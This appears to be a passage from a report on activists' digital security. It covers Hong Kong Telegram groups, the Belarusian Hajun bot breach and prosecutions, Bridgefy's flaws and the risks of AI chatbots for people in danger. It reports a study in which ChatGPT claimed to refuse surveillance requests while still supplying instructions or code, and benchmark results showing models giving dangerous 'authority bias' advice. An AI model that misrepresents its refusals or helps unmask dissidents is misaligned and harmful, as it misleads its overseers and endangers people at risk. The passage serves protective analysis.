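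Most groups had several administrators, so that if police captured one, the others could remove that person's powers before an officer used them to expel people or read the member list. Taking over a Belarusian channel after an arrest depended on the same precaution. Having several administrators protects control of the group but not information already on the captured phone. International Waters also had several, but once police had its member list, the administrators could only close the group.

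The same person often ran several groups through different pseudonymous accounts, which made it harder for an officer reading the chats to see how few people were in charge. But if those accounts were on one phone, police who seized it would gain access to all the groups at once and see that the same person ran them.

The ride scheme, which all 11 participants described, shows how much depended on administrators. Police were making arrests on public transport, so volunteers with cars drove people to and from the protests. A driver sent licence details to the administrator, who tried to verify the driver's identity and then put the driver in touch with a protester. The protester knew the licence number but not who the driver or the administrator was. Undercover officers signed up as drivers anyway, and several participants knew of arrests that followed. Every participant with front-line experience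 had used the scheme, and they said they had no choice but to trust it.

The licence check could not have kept police out, because a valid licence shows who a driver is but not whom the driver works for. It also left administrators with a list of the real names of people helping protesters escape, which is more dangerous than a list of pseudonyms. Vouching by riders who had already got home safely would have tested a driver's loyalty better, but it would have been too slow for the first night of a crackdown.

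### What users got wrong about Telegram and Signal

One participant wrongly thought that Telegram groups could use end-to-end encryption, and another had heard that terrorists used Telegram "because it is so secure". Cryptography Engineering's *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024) explains that even in one-to-one chats, end-to-end encryption is off until a user turns it on, separately for each conversation.

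One participant's group had chats on both WhatsApp and Telegram. Members discussed their actions on Telegram because they thought it was safer, though only the WhatsApp chat had end-to-end encryption. Telegram's hidden phone numbers and remote deletion were still reasons to prefer it.

Security also became a group decision. One participant tried to move friends to Signal but gave up when they preferred the app they knew. Another started using Telegram only because the group required it. Any tool that protects only those who adopt it faces the same obstacle, because a person who can't persuade the group to switch has to give up either the tool or the group.

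Signal has since dealt with the participants' main objection, that it exposed the phone numbers of people who covered their faces at marches, and partly with another, that nobody could delete other members' messages:

- Signal (2024) hid phone numbers by default from anyone who had not already saved them, and added usernames for making contact. Users still need a number to register.
- A sender can delete a message for everyone within 24 hours. Signal calls this "a best effort", and it fails on an offline phone just as Telegram's version does.
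- Administrators may now be able to delete other people's messages. Signal's help page does not mention it, but NewReleases' *mautrix/signal v0.2604.0*, an April 2026 release note for software that links Signal to another chat network, lists support for "admin message deletes". In July administrators also gained a way to end a group for everyone, according to Releasebot's *Signal Desktop Updates & Release Notes*.
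- Polls arrived in November 2025, but Signal shows members who voted for what, so they can't replace the anonymous polls on Telegram.

Signal groups are also limited to 1,000 members, so Signal could not have hosted the large groups. For a small group whose members have met, most of the objections from 2019 no longer apply. Signal also stores little data that police could demand. When an American grand jury asked about 37 phone numbers, Signal had information on six accounts, and the request covered only the times each account was created and last connected.

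### Bridgefy

Participants at the front sometimes lost their connection when the network was overloaded. They then sent paid text messages, looked for Wi-Fi, or used hand signals. A cutting motion with two fingers meant the front needed scissors, and circling the head with the arms meant it needed helmets. Hand signals leave no record, and police would have to be watching to see them.

Bridgefy, a mesh app like the ones Iranians tried in January 2026, was supposed to solve this. News reports described a jump in downloads in September 2019. Most participants had heard of it, but none had got it to work, and those who had never been on the front line thought it was more widely used than front-line participants had observed. In the South China Morning Post's *We tested a messaging app used by Hong Kong protesters*, a reporter who tried it on the street got an answer after half an hour, which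 is too slow for someone who needs to know immediately which road the police have closed.

People who did get the app working were in more danger than they knew. The same four researchers analysed it in 2020, and *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues, 2021) reported that an attacker could track its users, map who was in contact with whom, read their private messages and impersonate anyone. An attacker could also shut down the whole network with one message containing a decompression bomb, a small file that expands to an enormous size when a phone opens it.

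Bridgefy's developers responded in October 2020 by adopting the encryption protocol that Signal uses, and then advertised the app again for dangerous situations. Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson found in *Breaking Bridgefy, again* that this had not fixed most of the problems. Attackers could still track users and pose as others in public broadcasts, and the malicious message still worked in a limited form. An attacker could also get between two people when they first made contact, and the app gave them no way to detect this by comparing keys.

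The new attack on private messages exploited the delay between when Bridgefy queued a message and when it looked up the key to encrypt it with. During that delay, an attacker could attach their own key to the conversation, and the app would encrypt the message to the attacker. The flaw was in how Bridgefy had connected Signal's protocol to the rest of the app, not in the protocol itself. Another product's claim to use Signal's encryption is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

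The researchers reported these flaws in May 2021. In July the developers said they would not announce them because they feared for their users' safety, but promised to stop calling the app "end-to-end" encrypted in their posts. That left users unable to judge their risk. A version released on 14 August 2021 stopped the private-message attack, but by February 2022 the researchers still could not tell whether the developers had fixed the broadcasts. Benjamin Finn's guide to mesh apps for Reporters Without Borders still recommends Bridgefy as having the same encryption as Signal, and warns only about registration.

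The problem extends beyond one company. *Amigo* (2025), a paper proposing a new mesh network design, argues that earlier mesh networks could not encrypt group messages efficiently and that their designers had tested them in far easier conditions than those of a real protest.

### After the national security law

The interviews ended in July 2020, weeks after the law took effect, so they can't show how many small groups kept these habits and how many dissolved. The fate of some public channels is easier to follow because their administrators went to court.

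Ng Man-ho owned the Telegram channel SUCK Channel, which began in August 2019 and had more than 100,000 members when police arrested him a year later. He was one of three administrators, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Owner of Hong Kong Telegram channel popular during 2019 protests found guilty* (2022). Wong's *Hong Kong protests* reports that prosecutors accused him of conspiring with at least 15 anonymous users. Their anonymity did not protect him, and sharing the work did not reduce his responsibility. A judge found him guilty on seven counts, and he is serving six and a half years. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong court rejects Telegram channel admin's bid to challenge conviction* (2023) reports that the Court of Appeal refused him permission to challenge the conviction in March 2023.

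Siu Cheung-lung, an insurance agent, was sentenced to just under five years in prison for Telegram posts that included calls to throw petrol bombs and pour acid on government supporters, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hefty jail term for Hong Kong Telegram channel admin* (2021). His channel had 21,862 subscribers, and the charges covered 17 posts made over less than three weeks in November 2019. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong protests* reports that the court also confiscated the HK$1.64 million (about US$210,000) he earned from the channel. Payments from subscribers leave a trail that investigators can follow even after messages are deleted.

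The power to delete posts, an administrator's main means of protection, was used against Hui Pui-yee. She was jailed for three years after admitting liability for more than 9,000 messages on a Telegram channel that encouraged attacks on police and government supporters, the South China Morning Post reported. The judge said that as an administrator she could have deleted posts, according to The Standard's *Telegram channel operator gets three year jail sentence*. Belarusian courts have treated deleting messages as proof of leadership, so both moderating a channel and failing to moderate one have counted against administrators.

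These cases involved calls for violence, so they are weak evidence of the risk to someone who organised rides or first aid. Even after the national security law was available, prosecutors relied mostly on ordinary incitement offences and a colonial-era sedition law. They also used the sedition law against people who had no organising role. Chan Tai-sum, a delivery worker, got a year for 39 statements on LIHKG and in Telegram groups and for inciting an unlawful assembly, the South China Morning Post reported. The South China Morning Post's *Jobless man jailed for sedition after sharing social media posts* reports that a 53-year-old man got four months for sharing 23 posts.

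Joseph John, a Portuguese national born in Hong Kong, received a five-year sentence under the national security law. He had managed social media accounts for the Hong Kong Independence Party, which is based in Britain, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Portuguese national sentenced to 5 years in Hong Kong prison* (2024). The party's foreign base did not protect him, because Hong Kong police could still arrest him.

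Since 23 March 2026, police investigating national security cases can also demand the password to a phone. Refusing can lead to a year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000 (about US$12,800), and giving false information can lead to up to three years in prison. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026), the duty covers suspects, owners, users and anyone whom an officer reasonably believes to know the password. Police can therefore make this demand of each protester who shares an account or a phone. Prosecutors generally cannot use the fact that someone handed over a password as evidence against them, but they can use whatever they find on the phone.

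JURIST's *Hong Kong amends security law to allow police to demand phone passwords* (2026) warns that doctors and lawyers may have to give up confidential material, because a duty of confidentiality does not excuse refusing a police demand for a password. Lawyers can still claim legal privilege, under a strict timetable. In response to critics, the Hong Kong government says police must normally first get a magistrate's warrant to search the device, but the rules allow a search without one when getting a warrant is not reasonably practicable.

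The rules also let police search whatever the phone can reach, as well as what is stored on it. Telegram keeps group chats on its servers and loads them when a member logs in. Police no longer have to choose between keeping the phone in flight mode to preserve its contents and connecting it to see the rest of the chat, because they can copy the phone offline and then connect it. Removing the arrested member quickly still matters, because it can cut off access to the history on the server even if police already have the copy on the phone.

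## How a message bot exposed its sources in Belarus

In early 2025, police in Belarus took a phone that led them to hundreds of people who had written to the same Telegram bot. The phone's owner had probably never met them, whereas a phone seized in Hong Kong mostly exposed people its owner had chosen to talk to. The bot collected reports for Belaruski Hajun, a project that tracked military movements inside the country. It contained no AI, but it is the closest precedent for a chatbot serving people at risk, because it invited strangers to write privately to an organisation they trusted and kept their messages.

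### Three years of reports

Anton Matolka, a blogger and photographer, created the project in early 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, partly through Belarus. People across Belarus reported troop columns, military trains and aircraft. A small group of activists published the reports on a channel with about 345,000 subscribers, and Ukrainian media relied on it.

Opposition channels had used bots in much the same way during the 2020 protests, but for weeks rather than years. Hajun's bot was still taking messages in February 2025. A Minsk court had declared the channel extremist material on 18 March 2022, about three weeks into the war, according to a judgment quoted by Dissidentby and Human Constanta. Anyone who wrote to the bot after that was contacting a banned project, and a record of the message could support a criminal charge.

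### The breach of 5 February 2025

Matolka announced the breach on the day it happened. He said an outside account had got into the chat where the bot's messages were collected, and he did not know how much it had copied. Odessa Journal's *The monitoring project Belarusian Hajun has ceased operations* quotes him blaming human error, "and this error was mine". He warned that people were at risk if their messages or accounts could identify them, and advised anyone who had used the same Telegram account for a long time to delete it and open a new one. In Pozirk's *Biełaruski Hajun reports data breach*, he says the critical vulnerabilities were fixed but "we could not fully protect people". He does not explain the error in either report.

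Within days, an opposition Telegram channel called Digital Intelligence Team published a technical explanation, which Militarnyi's *Belarus Arrests Citizen After Telegram Bot Breach Exposes Informants* (2025) relays. According to the channel, police used an invitation link created in 2022 that still worked. Anyone who joined could read earlier messages. The bot had also stored each sender's Telegram ID, a number that stays the same when people change their name, username or privacy settings.

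A year later, Nasha Niva's *Polina Zyl sentenced* (2026) reported that officers had found the old link on the phone of Zyl, an activist in the opposition group European Belarus. She had been one of the project's administrators, probably the only one living in Belarus, and had been in hiding for fear of arrest over the 2020 protests. After detaining her and getting into her phone, officers used the link to join the chat and download the messages along with the senders' IDs and usernames.

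The two reconstructions agree with each other and with Matolka's admission, so the main cause is fairly well established. The reconstructions may not be independent, since Nasha Niva could have drawn on the channel's explanation. Justice for Journalists' *Belarusian Hajun* (2025) adds that the account that joined is believed to belong to an officer of GUBAZIK, the organised crime police, but it cites Nasha Niva as its source.

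How police found Zyl is less certain. In one version, her boyfriend, Maksim Shukanau, fell ill, and police received an alert when the couple gave a hospital their documents. Shukanau told cellmates that officers had seized them near a Minsk shopping centre, and Nasha Niva suggests that a camera may have recognised their faces. Either is plausible, since the interior ministry counted 60,000 cameras with face and number-plate recognition in March 2025, according to the EUAA. In both versions, the officers had come about the 2020 marches and learned of the link to Hajun by chance, which the people who wrote to the bot could not have prevented.

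Police-linked channels also published screenshots in which an account identified as Matolka's tells Zyl that giving someone in Belarus access to the bot is "a violation of all possible rules". The channels had a motive to edit the screenshots, but Nasha Niva treats them as authentic. If they are, the team knew about the danger and left the access in place.

It is unclear whether Zyl was still an administrator in 2025. Removing her would not have been enough, because anyone with the invitation link could still use it to join. The project also had to cancel the link. Since 2021, Telegram has let administrators set an expiry date for invitation links, and it also lets them hide a group's earlier messages from new members. Either setting would have kept this link from opening the archive, but anyone who got in another way could still have found the stored IDs.

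Matolka's advice to abandon old accounts makes sense because of those IDs. An account used for years has probably appeared in groups with its owner's real name or phone number visible, so police are more likely to have already matched its ID to a person. A new account protects only future messages, because the old ID remains in the copy that police made.

### Arrests and trials

Within days, Militarnyi reported the first arrest, of Maksim Nikitenko, a 42-year-old worker at the Mazyr oil refinery. On 7 February a Telegram channel linked to the security forces promised Hajun's contributors lighter punishment if the project shut down, according to Euroradio's *“Belarusian Hayun” announced it is shutting down* (2025). Hajun closed that day. The closure did not affect the copied archive, and the arrests continued.

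Viasna has confirmed more detentions in the Hajun case every few months. The Kyiv Independent reported Viasna's October count in *Belarus detains at least 88 over alleged ties to military monitoring group* (2025), and Reform.news reported the June count in *Another Detention Reported In "Hajun Case"* (2026).

| Date | Viasna's minimum count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | 22 arrested | Pozirk |
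| 13 October 2025 | 88 detained | Kyiv Independent |
| December 2025 | 122 detained and convicted | Dissidentby and Human Constanta |
| February 2026 | 183 detained or convicted | EUAA |
| June 2026 | 200 convicted | Reform.news |
| 3 December 2026 | 237 convicted, of 242 known defendants | Charter 97 |

The counts use different units, so they give only a rough idea of the pace. They also miss many people. In 2026, the interior ministry added 526 people convicted of "facilitating extremist activities" to its list of people it considers involved in extremist activity, according to Reform.news' *Viasna Has Information On 234 Confirmed Convictions In The “Hajun Case”* (2026). Viasna says the overwhelming majority were Hajun defendants. If that means at least three-quarters, the ministry listed at least 395 people over Hajun in part of one year, well above the 234 convictions Viasna had confirmed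 by then.

Viktoria Rudenkova of Viasna thought the number of people tried could reach a thousand, according to Charter 97's *Up To 1,000 People May Be Tried In The "Belaruskag Gayun" Case* (2025). She reasoned that police hold a database of everyone who wrote to the bot. The 2026 additions to the list make her guess look reasonable.

Most defendants serve sentences of restricted freedom at home, though courts have sent some to prison. The usual charge carries up to five years. Zyl, who had already received a one-year sentence for the protests, got three years in a penal colony in March 2026. Shukanau got four years.

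Many of those convicted were not activists. Nasha Niva's *Minsk accountant sentenced in the Hayun case* (2026) describes a chief accountant and tax consultant with a young son. Officers detained Iryna Levina as she left a cancer clinic in Mazyr, and a court gave her four years of restricted freedom, according to Reform.news' *Mazyr Woman With Cancer Sentenced To Four Years Of “Home Confinement”*. *Mass persecution continues in Belarus over the Belarusian Hajun case* (2026), from the Ukrainian journalists' union NUJU, describes a woman who worked for a farm-machinery maker and belonged to the official youth union. Police probably had little reason to suspect her before they read the archive.

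A human rights specialist told the EUAA that one message to the project was reportedly enough to attract the authorities' attention. Reform.news' *Some Defendants in 'Hajun Case' Offered Chance to Avoid Prosecution Through Payments* describes a man detained over one message, whom officers allegedly asked to pay several thousand dollars to a state medical centre. He paid, received no documents and stayed free. Other defendants' families made similar "donations", but the defendants still went to prison.

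The messages could also be old. In the judgment that Dissidentby and Human Constanta quote, the defendant had contacted the bot by 10 February 2023, two years before the breach. The court did not establish exactly where the person was at the time. It was enough for the court that they were somewhere in Belarus and made contact because they disagreed with Russia's war.

### Fake bots and planted contacts

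Police can also identify senders by building copies of real bots, which requires no hacking. Reform.news' *BIC Denies Reports Of Chatbot Hack And Warns Of Clone* describes a copy of the bot run by the Belarusian Investigative Center, a group of exiled journalists. The two bots' names differed by one underscore, which few people would notice on a phone.

The copy appeared alongside a claim that the security services had hacked the centre's real bot. Raman Protasevich, the former NEXTA editor arrested on the diverted flight, made the claim on television two days after the KGB declared the centre an extremist formation. The centre denied it, called the screenshots fake, and said that as far as it knew, people who had written to the real bot faced no additional risk. It had already closed the bot and asked people to send private messages to its channel instead. Closing the bot makes a lookalike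 easier to spot, but the messages still accumulate in an account that someone has to protect. A false report of a breach also helps the police, because it frightens sources away and makes the next real warning less credible.

Another fake bot exploited the Hajun breach itself. According to Reform.news' *BYSOL Warns Of Fake Evacuation Service Bot*, a link circulated to a bot offering prompt evacuation to people who had sent Hajun information and feared for their safety. BYSOL, a foundation that helps people flee, said it used no bots for such requests and warned that subscribing to a fake bot had already led to prosecutions. People were most likely to fall for it while they were frightened and looking for help. BYSOL publishes a single list of its genuine contacts on its website, but this only protects people who check it.

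Officers have also fabricated cases by opening Peramoha and similar bots on detainees' phones and laptops. Dissidentby and Human Constanta count at least 29 people detained for trying to join the Kastus Kalinouski Regiment, a Belarusian unit in Ukraine's armed forces, or for registering with its bot.

A contact made by an officer looks the same in the bot's records as one made by the phone's owner. Only the time might distinguish them, if the owner can prove they were already in custody, and a Belarusian court may ignore that proof. A designer can reduce the danger by not creating a lasting record when someone only opens a bot. This limits the evidence the organisation itself creates, but officers can still fabricate a contact and photograph the phone's screen.

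### What a bot needs to keep

Hajun's number of senders is not public, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose 100 new people write to a bot every day. If the bot keeps everything for three years, it holds records on 100 × 365 × 3 = 109,500 people. If it deletes each record after seven days, it never holds records on more than 700. With seven-day deletion, police who copied the archive once would get records on less than 1 per cent as many people, and a message from February 2023 would have been deleted two years before anyone opened the link.

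Deletion gives less protection against an intruder who stays inside. Someone who reads the same bot unnoticed for 30 days collects the 700 records already there and about 3,000 more as they arrive. Mediazona's *The Sword of Damocles over The Black Book* (2022) reports that the officer inside the Black Book of Belarus had access to its tips and spent ten months there. At 100 new senders a day, ten months of access would expose about 30,000 people even with seven-day deletion. Along with retention limits, bot operators therefore need regular checks on who can read incoming messages.

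The deletion also has to reach every copy. In Hajun's case it would have had to cover the editors' chat, the bot's store of IDs, and any backups or exports on editors' computers. The sender's phone also shows their side of the conversation until they delete it, and the EUAA cites reports that Belarusian officers have recovered erased material from devices. Telegram created another lasting record in August 2020 with a test poll asking Belarusians whom they had voted for. According to Nasha Niva's *Telegram deleted its official Belarusian channel*, the poll drew 2.41 million votes, and the authorities returned to it years later.

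With short retention, editors can't go back to a source with a question, or check whether someone whose report looks doubtful has been reliable before. Most of what Hajun published didn't require either. It required only the kind of vehicle, the place and the time, which an editor could write down in a separate file before deleting the message and the sender's ID. A project that wants to follow trusted sources for longer could keep records on only those few people, with their agreement, and delete everyone else's.

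### What language models add to a captured archive

Removing the sender's ID now protects people less than it did. An officer with thousands of unsigned messages used to have to read each one for clues. At two minutes a message, the 109,500 messages in the example (if each person sent one) would take 3,650 hours, about two years of full-time work. A language model can sort that many short texts in hours, in any mix of Belarusian and Russian.

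Much of the identifying information is in the content of the messages. Someone might write that a column passed under their window as they got home from a night shift, as it had the previous Tuesday. That gives a street, a work pattern and two times. Belarusian police can already get location records from mobile operators, and few phones would match both times. A photograph from a window narrows things further, and newer models can reason about images and text together. The Kyiv Independent reported that most of the Hajun arrests were in the Gomel region, which borders Ukraine, as one would expect since senders reported what was happening near their homes.

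A model can also help identify a source by comparing their spelling, favourite phrases and way of mixing languages with posts written under a real name. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the privacy risks of language models, warns that an attacker can use a model to infer personal attributes such as age or sex from public posts, and that this can lead to identifying the author. It says the danger is growing partly because models are becoming more capable and more widely available, so attacks that once needed skilled people now need much less expertise.

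That general warning doesn't establish how likely a model would be to identify the author of three short messages about trucks. Short texts give little evidence of style, and many people write alike, so a model would probably produce many wrong names. Wrong names matter less to Belarusian police than they would to a court that required proof. Officers can search the homes and phones of all ten people on a list to find the sender, even though the other nine had nothing to do with the messages.

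The reports on the Hajun case don't mention police using language models, and police who had IDs and usernames would hardly have needed them. But an organisation that keeps old messages has to plan for the tools police will have when they take the archive, which may be years after people sent the messages.

States already use software to read what dissidents write. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites an OpenAI threat report on accounts that the company banned in February 2025 and attributed to China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to debug a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations and passed the results to Chinese authorities. They had also used it to translate protest announcements and analyse screenshots of posts about Uyghur rights protests. Hussain also cites research on Russia's Oculus project, which automatically detects banned text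 and monitors the people who share it, and on Iranian agencies' use of language analysis to gauge public opinion.

Between March and May 2026, Hussain put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to the public ChatGPT website, on subjects that included profiling and unmasking individuals, and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of the requests. In some cases it said it was refusing but still supplied instructions or working code. Hussain chose the requests to bring out a range of answers, so 33 of 55 does not measure how often ChatGPT would help in general, and explaining a method is not the same as carrying it out on a captured archive. Still, the answers suggest that a police force without specialists could get started.

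OpenAI could ban those accounts because their operators used its service. But a government can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers, where no company sees the requests. An organisation in exile therefore can't rely on AI companies to stop police from analysing a stolen archive.

An AI assistant would usually hold more revealing material than Hajun did, because Hajun's sources described trucks, while people who ask a chatbot for advice tend to describe themselves. Du and colleagues note that chat histories contain habits, preferences and secrets. Someone asking how to leave the country, or what to tell an investigator, may have to give their job, their town and the names of relatives to get a useful answer. Deleting the name on the account would leave those details in the text.

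## Deciding whether an AI tool is worth its risk

Since a chatbot's users would usually reveal more than Hajun's sources did, a group that wants to offer one should first decide whether to have it at all. A group that starts by choosing a product will find it hard to conclude that a printed page would have done the job. A better order is:

1. Name the task in one sentence. "Tell people in Belarus what to do when police call them in for questioning" is specific enough to assess, and "use AI in our work" is not.
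2. List who would use the tool and what they would reveal, including what they would add unasked and what they would give away about other people.
3. Write a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and whom it would hurt.
4. Estimate how many people could come to harm through exposure and how many through bad advice. Rough guesses are enough to show which is larger.
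5. Compare the tool with a web page, a search box or a person doing the same task.
6. Decide, and record what would change the decision.

### What groups use AI for

*Civil Society Deployment of AI*, a survey by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, drew 293 responses. Sixty-three respondents said their organisations used no AI. More than half of the other 230 used it in very limited ways, mostly for research, and only 49 used it for a wide range of tasks. Just 37 had experience building their own tools.

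Only 38 per cent of the 230 respondents clearly stated that they considered the ethical and human rights risks and tried to address them, and 28 per cent followed a specific framework or set of guidelines. The true shares may be higher, since some may have taken precautions they did not mention. According to CIVICUS's *Introduction and Methodology*, the survey went to the alliance's own members, so it describes established organisations much better than it describes networks in hiding.

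Six of the eight home-built tools that CIVICUS describes work on documents, social media posts or an organisation's own data. Policyful, for example, lets people in Turkey question an archive of laws and regulations. The other two take private questions from the public. Zuzi, built by the South African organisation GRIT, tells survivors of abuse about their rights and the legal services open to them. Ask Aunty, from the Arabic-language news outlet Raseef22, answers questions about sexual health. It requires no login, and an employee said Raseef22 stores only the user's country. The employee also said the team can see the questions, which may still identify people.

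Oh, Koh and Chang (2025) wrote *Generative AI Guide for Civil Society* for three Korean organisations to advise staff on what to type into commercial chatbots. They say that they do not mean to encourage anyone to use AI. Their model policy requires a steering committee to approve each use in advance and an AI officer to list what staff may and may not do. Staff must keep victim interviews and minutes of closed meetings out of prompts. They should also preferably use other tools for tasks that don't need AI. This rule is meant to save energy and water, but it also reduces data exposure. Oh, Koh and Chang based the guide partly on a survey that they admit was too small to be statistically significant.

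In *Secure prompting for the use of artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, Carlés warns that a prompt without names can still identify someone through details such as age, neighbourhood and job. Carlés suggests asking for a blank testimony template instead of pasting in a real testimony. For legal strategy, active complaints and lists of people at risk, the best practice is sometimes to use no AI.

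Both guides assume that a trained person decides what to enter, but a public chatbot takes input from frightened strangers, who type whatever they think will get them help.

### Agents for activists

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an American organisation that supports dissidents, goes much further. It promotes AI agents, language models that can use tools to take actions such as sending messages or building a website. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), HRF's chief strategy officer, Alex Gladstein, describes how the foundation adopted the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes. HRF and a company called Finite run Agent Camp, where activists learn to use agents in person. Since May, users have been able to choose between commercial models, whose makers can read their prompts, and a model on sealed hardware that is meant to keep the cloud operator from reading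 them.

Gladstein doesn't say how many activists the programme has trained, what they achieved or whether any of them came to harm. HRF runs the training, recommends products and gives grants in the field, so its account comes from an organisation that promotes the work it describes.

Human Rights Foundation's own toolkit, *AI for Individual Rights*, is more cautious. It warns that "Agents are not privacy tools" and tells users not to give them sensitive information, credentials or private files. One of Gladstein's examples is hard to reconcile with this advice. He imagines a pro-democracy organisation in Turkey with 20 employees, which gives its meeting transcripts and weekly updates to an AI that drafts donor and annual reports. Police who obtained the transcripts would learn who does what. Sealed hardware might reduce the danger, but the toolkit makes no exception for it.

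In February, Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026) reported that outside security specialists were also concerned about these agents. The same month, the Dutch data protection authority called such agents potential "Trojan horses" because they need broad access to email and files and can act without a person's approval, according to BABL AI's *Dutch Data Protection Authority Warns OpenClaw AI Agents Pose Major Cybersecurity* (2026).

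### Writing the threat model

A threat model for the Belarusian chatbot in the first step above could fit on one page. This one draws on methods police have already used in Belarus.

| Who might attack | What they want | What they can do | Whom it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer holding a detainee's phone | Proof of contact | Read the browser history and any open chat, or write to the chatbot from the phone | The owner and anyone named in the chat |
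| The security services | A list of everyone who asked | Capture a staff member's account, or build a fake copy | Everyone still in the records, and everyone who uses the copy |
| The state and its internet providers | To identify or stop users | Record visits, block the site or cut the connection | Users without a VPN, then all users |
| A court or agency abroad | Evidence in an unrelated case | Order the hosting company to hand over conversations | Anyone whose messages the company holds |

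Each row should lead to a design change or a reason not to build the tool. For example, deleting messages early protects people in the second and fourth rows but doesn't help a detainee whose browser still shows the visit.

However, the format starts from an attacker, so it leaves out people harmed by the tool's wrong answers. A group has to estimate that harm separately.

### Advisy, a chatbot for child activists

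Child Rights Connect's *Advisy Risk Assessment & Mitigation* (2026) covers both kinds of harm. Child Rights Connect, a network of children's rights organisations, built Advisy because children who defend human rights struggled to find specific answers in the large amount of material on its website. Anyone can use Advisy on the site without an account. A company called Chatbase runs it on a ChatGPT model, and it is supposed to answer only from a closed collection of checked resources. The assessment, finalised on 22 July, lists 25 risks in six groups.

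| What could go wrong | Risks | Main mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Someone identifies a child through the conversation, usage patterns, a shared, monitored or seized device, a breach, or the provider's data practices | 7 | No accounts, warnings not to share personal details, a quick-close button, advice on VPNs and clearing history, deletion of logs |
| The chatbot gives wrong law, invents organisations, encourages a dangerous act or mishandles a report of threats | 7 | Closed collection, standing disclaimer, no country-specific legal advice, referrals only to listed organisations |
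| A child becomes dependent on it, loses human contact or burns out | 3 | No memory between sessions, regular referrals to people |
| Hostile users probe it or misuse its answers | 2 | Only public material in the collection, adversarial testing |
| Children in most danger are least able to use it | 3 | Access over VPNs and slow connections, offline material through member organisations |
| Child Rights Connect cannot respond in time or control the platform | 3 | Staff review every three weeks, an email address for emergencies, tests after updates |

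Much of this work is careful. Child Rights Connect recognises that the danger may come from police or trusted adults, and admits that no chatbot design can protect a child whose phone has spyware on it. Advisy also never asks which country a child is in.

Other parts conflict with each other. The retention period is 30 days in one place and three weeks in two others. According to one entry, the chatbot shares nothing with ChatGPT, but another lists as a concern that OpenAI may process conversations under its own terms. The organisation plans to notify children after a breach, but because users have no accounts, it could do little more than post a notice on its website. It also stresses that its staff cannot see users' IP addresses in the Chatbase dashboard, but this does not rule out Chatbase seeing them.

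The chatbot has more gaps when a child faces arrest. Clearing the browser history helps only if the child does it before police take the phone. If a child writes that plainclothes officers are following them, the chatbot gives them an email address but doesn't alert staff. Staff review conversations every three weeks, so a message waits about ten days on average to be read. The logs also last about three weeks, so if a review is late, staff must either keep everyone's messages longer or delete some unread, possibly including a call for help.

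The assessment has no procedure for the arrest of a staff member who can open the dashboard. Two-factor authentication does little if police hold the person and the phone that receives the codes. Most of the staff are probably far from those police forces, but so was all of Hajun's team except one administrator. The 25 risks also don't include a state making it a crime to contact Advisy, as Belarus did with Hajun's bot.

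In a shutdown like Iran's, Advisy would be unreachable even over a VPN, and so would the emergency email address. Only the offline material would still work, and only for children who already had it. Child Rights Connect plans to distribute it through member organisations but gives no date. Where a shutdown is likely, children should receive this material before the chatbot is introduced.

The assessment doesn't mention fake copies, although they need less skill than any other attack. Advisy has no login, so a copy of its page would look complete, and the copy's operator could ask for a child's name and school, which the real Advisy avoids asking for. A short published list of things Advisy will never ask for would help children recognise a copy. Member organisations could also pass on the correct web address in person.

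Child Rights Connect also doesn't estimate how likely any of the risks is, or compare the chatbot with a better search box on the same website. The comparison matters because the original problem was that children couldn't find things on the site. A search box would not invent organisations, and children would probably tell it less about themselves. It would work less well for children who read poorly or write in a less common language. That is a fair argument for the chatbot, but Child Rights Connect doesn't make it in the assessment.

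### Bad advice as a harm

Even if no attacker ever obtains its data, an AI tool can endanger someone with a wrong answer, such as advice to go to the police. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models advise people whose circumstances rule out the usual options. It uses 400 messages written by hand, each from a fictional person in a situation documented by United Nations agencies or Human Rights Watch, and covers more than 80 regions. The messages leave out the main constraint, as people often do. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning, and the model has to infer that she lives under the Taliban's ban on secondary school for girls.

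Fifty-seven people with recent experience of living in the places described read 200 of the messages to check that the clues were fair, and recognised the situation in 189. Fifteen models then answered all 400 messages. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several measures, with higher scores for safer advice. On a sample, its scores closely matched those given by people from the regions (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

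| Model | Understood the situation | Advice the person could act on | Tone | Safety of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 4.21 | 2.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 2.97 | 1.97 | 2.56 | 2.04 |

All 15 models understood people's situations better than they advised on them, by 24 per cent on average. GPT-6.1 Sol had a gap of only 5 per cent, but its safety score was hardly better than that of Kimi K2.6, a much weaker adviser overall. Stronger models therefore don't reliably give safer advice, but they do sound more caring, which may make people more likely to follow a bad answer.

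The 47 scenarios about coercion by traffickers, gangs or corrupt officials had the worst physical safety scores, averaging 2.10 compared with 2.98 for the 236 scenarios about law and policy. In the coercion scenarios, the institutions that should help work against the victim, a problem dissidents often face with their own police.

Iranmanesh and colleagues use "authority bias" to describe models' recurring error of treating police and courts as neutral. Models told a North Korean teenager who had found a suspicious device to contact the local authorities. GPT-5.5 suggested that an undocumented Afghan girl, forced by a trafficker to beg in Tehran, call emergency numbers or tell the transit police, who would be more likely to detain her than protect her. In Turkmenistan, the security services were questioning a teacher about a brother abroad. When the teacher asked whether moving would be enough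 to avoid them, Gemini 3 Flash recommended focusing on daily routine.

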